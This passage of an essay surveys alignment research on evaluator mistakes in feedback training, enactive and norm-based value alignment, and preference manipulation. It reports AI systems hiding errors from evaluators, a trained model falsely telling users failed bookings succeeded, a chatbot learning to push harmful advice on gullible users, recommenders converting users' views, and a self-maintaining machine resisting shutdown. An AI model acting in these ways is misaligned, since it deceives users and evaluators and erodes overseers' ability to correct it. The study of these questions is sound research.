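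Lang and Forré describe the first step as the most speculative. If the evaluator lacks information that no amount of skill could recover, the designer can use the same network for both roles and give one copy less information. If she has the information but cannot understand it, they suggest prompting the network to think like a human evaluator or using a version from earlier in its training. But a prompt might change the network's answers without changing its activations. Some networks' activations indicate that a statement is false even when they output that it is true, so a network prompted to overlook a security hole might still represent it internally.

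Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, and comparing the method with standard training at different levels of visibility. Another test would use sparse autoencoders to check whether the adapted network misses what a person misses. Later work with people has tested a related claim, that evaluators' beliefs affect their feedback, but it studied beliefs about what a system could do, not about what it had done.

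*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people chose between faster and more cautious driving by an automated car. Beforehand, some watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

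### Giving the evaluator better evidence

Designers could instead try to prevent the evaluator's mistake. If she could see every command the assistant ran and whether it failed, she would score a hidden CUDA failure at −5. Under the standard method, hiding errors would then be worth 3 and showing them 3.5, so the assistant would correctly choose to show them without any model of her beliefs. This is the better solution when designers can record the relevant facts in a form that the evaluator can understand and the assistant cannot alter.

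Full records may take too long to read, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow evaluations of the full record with many quicker ones. The result will depend on how the learner combines them. Suppose the evaluator checks a fraction *f* of the hidden failures. She gives −5 to those and −2 to the rest, so a learner that averages her scores will value a hidden failure at −2 − 3*f*. Hiding errors will still score better unless she checks more than two thirds of them. A learner that uses only the checked cases needs just enough of them for a reliable estimate.

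Better tools can also let people see what they previously had to infer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from where they had predicted. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that tools will ever make every fact of interest visible.

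Giving an evaluator more data does not help if she cannot understand it. A drone might send its operator all its laser measurements, but she may be unable to tell what objects they show. An explanation could help her, but if the drone's own software writes it, her approval may reward whatever explanation she finds convincing, even if it is wrong. She then has to judge the explanation instead of the measurements, which helps only if the explanation is easier to check.

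A second reviewer may catch some of the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which criticisms written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In other experiments they cite, two AI systems debated a question, and human judges got better at finding the right answer when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. How much a reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. If each misses 20 per cent of the security holes, together they will miss only 4 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but still 20 per cent when they have the same blind spots.

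Even an evaluator who sees everything that happened may be wrong about what the system will do next. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that takes a short route along a cliff. An evaluator may prefer this route because she assumes the car will always drive perfectly, but it may still make mistakes after training. They recommend showing evaluators recent, representative examples of the system's behaviour. A selection that left out the system's failures would manipulate evaluators.

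In simulations, the system did best at three of the four levels of reliability tested when the evaluator had accurate beliefs about how reliable it was. When it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, however, it did better with an evaluator who assumed it never did. The best belief for an evaluator may therefore depend on how the system learns from her choices as well as on how well it performs.

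Friedl and colleagues identify a limit on what better feedback can achieve. They consider a system that answers questions about things its evaluator cannot observe, and that earns a reward when she judges an answer correct. If her mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, then any system capable enough to earn the maximum reward in all conditions will give the answers she would believe. Such a system could use an excellent model of her beliefs to repeat her mistakes.

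Correct feedback throughout training does not remove the risk. Suppose a system learns to find bugs from examples that an engineer has labelled correctly. It could learn to report whether the code contains a bug, or to report what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce either kind. The result does not show that the method will produce the wrong kind, and it does not rule out methods that also examine a system's internal workings.

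A designer can also combine better evidence with belief models. In the code example, the evaluator had to notice only one security hole for the learner to correct her score for the one she missed. A tool or second reviewer could point out that one hole, even if they missed many others. But if nobody recognised a certain kind of harm in any of the examples, the designer could not learn from the evaluator's scores how much she minded it and would have to ask her.

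## Is coordinating well with people the same as sharing their values?

An assistant that hides its errors can seem to work well with the person who evaluates it. Even so, some philosophers and AI researchers want to base alignment, which means making AI systems act according to human values, less on inferred preferences and more on how machines live and interact with people. Their proposals include building machines that resemble us more closely and having machines follow the norms of the communities and roles they work in. If either proposal succeeded, a machine might need a much simpler model of what each person believes and wants.

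### Making machines more like us

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon starts from the worry that a machine told to solve climate change might decide to get rid of people. He says existing approaches try to prevent this by defining the machine's objective more carefully. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Cannon counts this among the existing approaches because such a machine still has an objective, only a more abstract one. He thinks the underlying trouble is that the machine cannot tell which features of a problem matter to us.

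On the enactive account, what matters to an organism follows from the kind of body it has to keep going. Cannon builds two linked arguments on this idea:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on the kind of being it is.
3. So what a being values depends on the kind of being it is.
4. Similar kinds of being will have shared values.
5. So if AI systems and humans are similar kinds of being, they will have shared values.

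He concludes that designers should make AI as similar to humans as possible, an approach he calls "ontological alignment". Such an AI would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings, extend its abilities with tools, and have to maintain itself as an organism does.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because values can depend on the kind of being and on other things too. Ana and her neighbour are the same kind of being, but one may want coffee and the other tea. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing, since people are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. He claims only that similar beings would tend to agree on what the problem is, even if they disagreed about the solution.

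But agreeing on what is relevant may not help much. A burglar and a homeowner both care whether the door is locked. Two hungry people with one loaf are in conflict because they both want to eat it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out, a robot that adopted Ana's desire for coffee would try to get coffee for itself.

A robot that had to maintain itself might also resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Russell, whom Cannon quotes, warns that even a machine with the simple goal of fetching coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Cannon's design would give the machine that reason from the start, whatever its task. Cannon mentions a different drawback, that a machine more like us would lose advantages such as never getting tired.

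A machine also probably does not have to resemble us to know what matters to us. The online essay *The AI is the model* proposes that a machine should model a person's *umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as it exists for a particular creature. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and of mammals, which it detects by smell and warmth. We can describe that world without being ticks. To understand someone's wish to go to the gym, a machine needs a model of her concept of a gym as well as a variable for her desire. The essay argues that her values cannot be cleanly separated from the rest of this model. If so, a value learner does not need a metabolism, but it does need to represent more about people than a reward function.

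Language models provide some evidence for this. In 2016, researchers considered it hard to get a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that a language model can already identify which of the two is more likely to belong to someone. It learned this from text, without a body or any need to keep itself alive.

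### What reinforcement learning shares with enactive ideas

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, find reinforcement learning closer to the enactive view than most AI approaches. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own experience by acting, and it evaluates actions by their later consequences. A simpler control system, such as a thermostat, responds only to its current distance from its target. An agent can also learn things by acting that it cannot learn by watching. A system that has only watched traffic lights may predict the next colour correctly without having learned what to do when a light breaks.

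However, designers still set the agent's reward, and the agent does not have to maintain its own existence. Most systems also treat perception as a step before action and the body as an implementation detail. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest that it might maintain its battery charge, the condition of its hardware or its learned skills. They do not offer an algorithm for closing these gaps. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) likewise concedes that enactive concepts such as sense-making have been hard to turn into working programs.

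An external reward is useful for value learning because inverse reinforcement learning uses it to represent what the person wants. If a robot's standards of success came from its own need to keep going, its designer would have to find another way to make Ana's wishes count. When its battery was low, the robot might have good reason, by its own standards, not to make her coffee. An assistant may therefore be better off without standards of this kind, the enactive feature that reinforcement learning most clearly lacks.

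### Can a machine take part in the interaction?

Enactivism raises a further difficulty for anyone who hopes that interaction will align machines. Participatory sense-making requires at least two self-maintaining agents, and present machines may not qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros examine language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024), using three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
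- Normativity: some things are good or bad for the system because they help or threaten its continued existence.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its actions, and it adjusts its relation to its surroundings according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A language model, by contrast, depends on people to keep it running, gets its training objective from outside, and acts only when something prompts it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools can bring a model closer to meeting the third condition, but argue that they don't help it meet the first two.

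Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, conclude that talking to a chatbot is weaker than participatory sense-making. They call it *susceptive sense-making*, because the human alone takes up the meaning of the exchange and carries it forward. They are especially concerned about a lack of friction. A friend who hears about the same problem repeatedly may get tired of it, start to worry, or suggest another way of looking at it, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. This matters on the enactive account because people develop by dealing with this kind of tension.

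A smoother exchange can also contain less evidence about the people in it. An angry colleague may write shorter emails or leave questions unanswered, and a reader who notices this might phone. If the colleague has a chatbot write the emails, the signs of anger may disappear. A machine trying to learn from those emails what the colleague wanted would lose the same clue.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes the opposing view that a model participates in making meaning, even though it lacks biological autonomy, because the model and its user keep influencing each other. The disagreement is partly about what counts as participation. But if Cuffari and colleagues are right about the difference, evidence that people understand each other through interaction does not show that people and machines can do the same. When someone gets on well with a chatbot, she may have done most of the adjusting.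 Cuffari and colleagues describe how early users of ChatGPT would tell it that more information was coming, but it would immediately give a long, useless answer anyway, so they had to make an extra effort to keep it from answering too soon.

### Following norms and roles

A machine that cannot be a full partner in an interaction could still follow the same rules as everyone else. Leibo and colleagues argue that people with conflicting values manage to live together because they have norms and institutions for preventing and settling conflicts, not because they all share some hidden goal. On this view, a machine should aim to behave appropriately in its setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit an assistant in a kindergarten.

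Their definition of a norm combines conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if strangers across a community share a convention of approving of it or disapproving of its opposite. People can state some norms, such as laws, as rules. They can recognise others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, but cannot state them exactly.

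A robot could learn social norms without a variable for anyone's desires. If guests frown whenever somebody opens Ana's bedroom door, the robot can learn to keep it shut without knowing why they mind. If the robot also knew that refusing birthday cake is rude, it would have less reason to infer that everyone who eats a slice likes cake.

But some norms are about mental states. When the classroom helper threw away a bag with a cupcake in it, whether she had done something wrong depended on whether she knew what was inside. A norm against misleading people likewise requires a robot to keep track of what they believe. If Ana thinks the coffee is still on the left, the robot may mislead her by saying nothing. Relying on norms can therefore reduce the need to infer desires while increasing the need to represent beliefs.

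A related proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects agree on. On this view, someone who compares two chatbot answers is usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, so her choice is evidence about a standard rather than about her own tastes. The standard can differ from users' tastes. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but society could still decide to give copyright holders a veto.

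The proposal still requires preference inference, because an assistant must learn what each user wants. The paper treats this as a separate task from learning how to assist people properly, and suggests that a structured model of human decision-making could serve as the assistant's theory of mind. In Ana's kitchen, the standards for a good assistant might require the robot to ask when it is unsure and to stop offering tea after she has refused, but the robot would still have to learn whether she wants coffee.

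Norms can also be bad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, partly because others ask them more often. A scheduling assistant that learned only from approval and disapproval could learn to give these tasks to women. Its designer could object only by appealing to a value that the existing norm does not reflect.

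Another difficulty is that values often concern people who cannot respond with approval or disapproval. Suppose Ana asks the robot to bake a cake for a guest who is coming tomorrow and is allergic to nuts. The guest is not there to frown when the robot reaches for the almonds, so the robot needs information about her that it can use in her absence. Situations without precedents create a similar problem. If a visitor cries in the kitchen while Ana is out, should the robot tell Ana? It could treat the crying as a confidence to keep or an emergency to report, but to choose, it has to understand what each norm is meant to protect.

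### Getting along by changing the person

Suppose the robot keeps offering Ana tea until she comes to prefer it. They then coordinate perfectly, but the robot has changed her preference instead of learning it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward function depend on the person's current state of mind, θ. This state includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the machine's action can change θ as well as the world.

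In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates the first one, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, his ratings add up as follows:

| Number of steps | Show him conspiracy theories every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
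| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the system can achieve a higher average reward per step after the change than is possible without it, then any system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the person, because the extra reward per step eventually outweighs any reward lost at the start.

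Planning less far ahead does not always help, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away and damages the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's evaluations should count, and find problems with all of them. The table describes five of the rules.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
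|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore all her earlier objections |
| The person at the start | The system can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

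Relying on initial wishes can also make a person miserable. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a change is bad. If Bob hated his first run but came to love running, the table would look the same, and most people would be glad that someone had encouraged him. An interactionist could add that friends and teachers change what we want all the time, and that De Jaegher and Di Paolo expect interactions to create new meanings. That is a good reason not to treat every change as manipulation. But because a teacher and a manipulator can both have a smooth relationship with someone, such a relationship is poor evidence that a machine has learned that person's values.

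Training on user feedback can produce manipulation that nobody intended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets, but the bookings failed and users could not see that they had. The model learned to tell users that the bookings had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

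In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, and some approved when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Mixing in safety training did little to stop this. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the study shows what training can do when such users exist, but provides little evidence of how common they are.

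Experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot can change what people value. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that had been instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

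The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale unless they were already there. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, and the control average could hide this drift if it combined high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for the shift. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this is only indirect evidence.

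A chatbot may influence people even without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations of at most ten minutes, with no persuasive aim, shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a non-interactive AI condition, but the effect was short-lived. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, although in these experiments they made that choice immediately afterwards.

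The timing of feedback matters for the same reason. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) warns that developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction, which is when a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its user is most appealing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring people's priorities before they talk to the system, independently of it, or again later. For Ana, a list of what she drank before the robot arrived might be enough. Even that list represents what she wanted, and without something like it, nobody could tell whether the robot had learned her taste or changed it.

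### The case against modelling people in detail

A machine that models people well enough to help them may also be able to get their approval without helping them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that detailed models of humans are therefore a hazard in themselves. They imagine an AI system that designs a transport network for a city. If the system has no model of people, their approval after examining its plan is fairly independent evidence that the plan is good. But if it can predict what people will approve of, it may have found a plan that only looks good to them.

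Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's plans are good and reviewers approve every good one. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad plans, an approved plan has a 91 per cent chance of being good. If the system learns to make its bad plans so appealing that equally careful reviewers approve 90 per cent of them, the chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance that a plan is good before review.

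Williams and colleagues' chatbot could have used information about which users were gullible to protect them, but training led it to exploit them instead. A bug could also do more harm in a system with a model of what people want. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a learned reward function, the system would pursue what people most dislike, whereas a system without such a model would have no reason to aim at that.

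Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that human models are hard to avoid. A system that designs bolts might manage without one, but a system that learns what Ana wants by definition builds a model of her. Removing explicit variables would not remove the hazard. Williams and colleagues' chatbot modeled users' gullibility without being given a variable for it, and an implicit model like this is harder for an engineer to find.

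Designers can still limit what they add. The robot needs information about where Ana last saw the coffee, but not about which arguments would persuade her to drink tea. Designers can also keep some reviewers' judgements out of the training data, so the system has less opportunity to learn what those reviewers will approve of. These precautions offer less protection if the robot runs on a language model, which will already have learned a good deal about how to persuade people from human writing.
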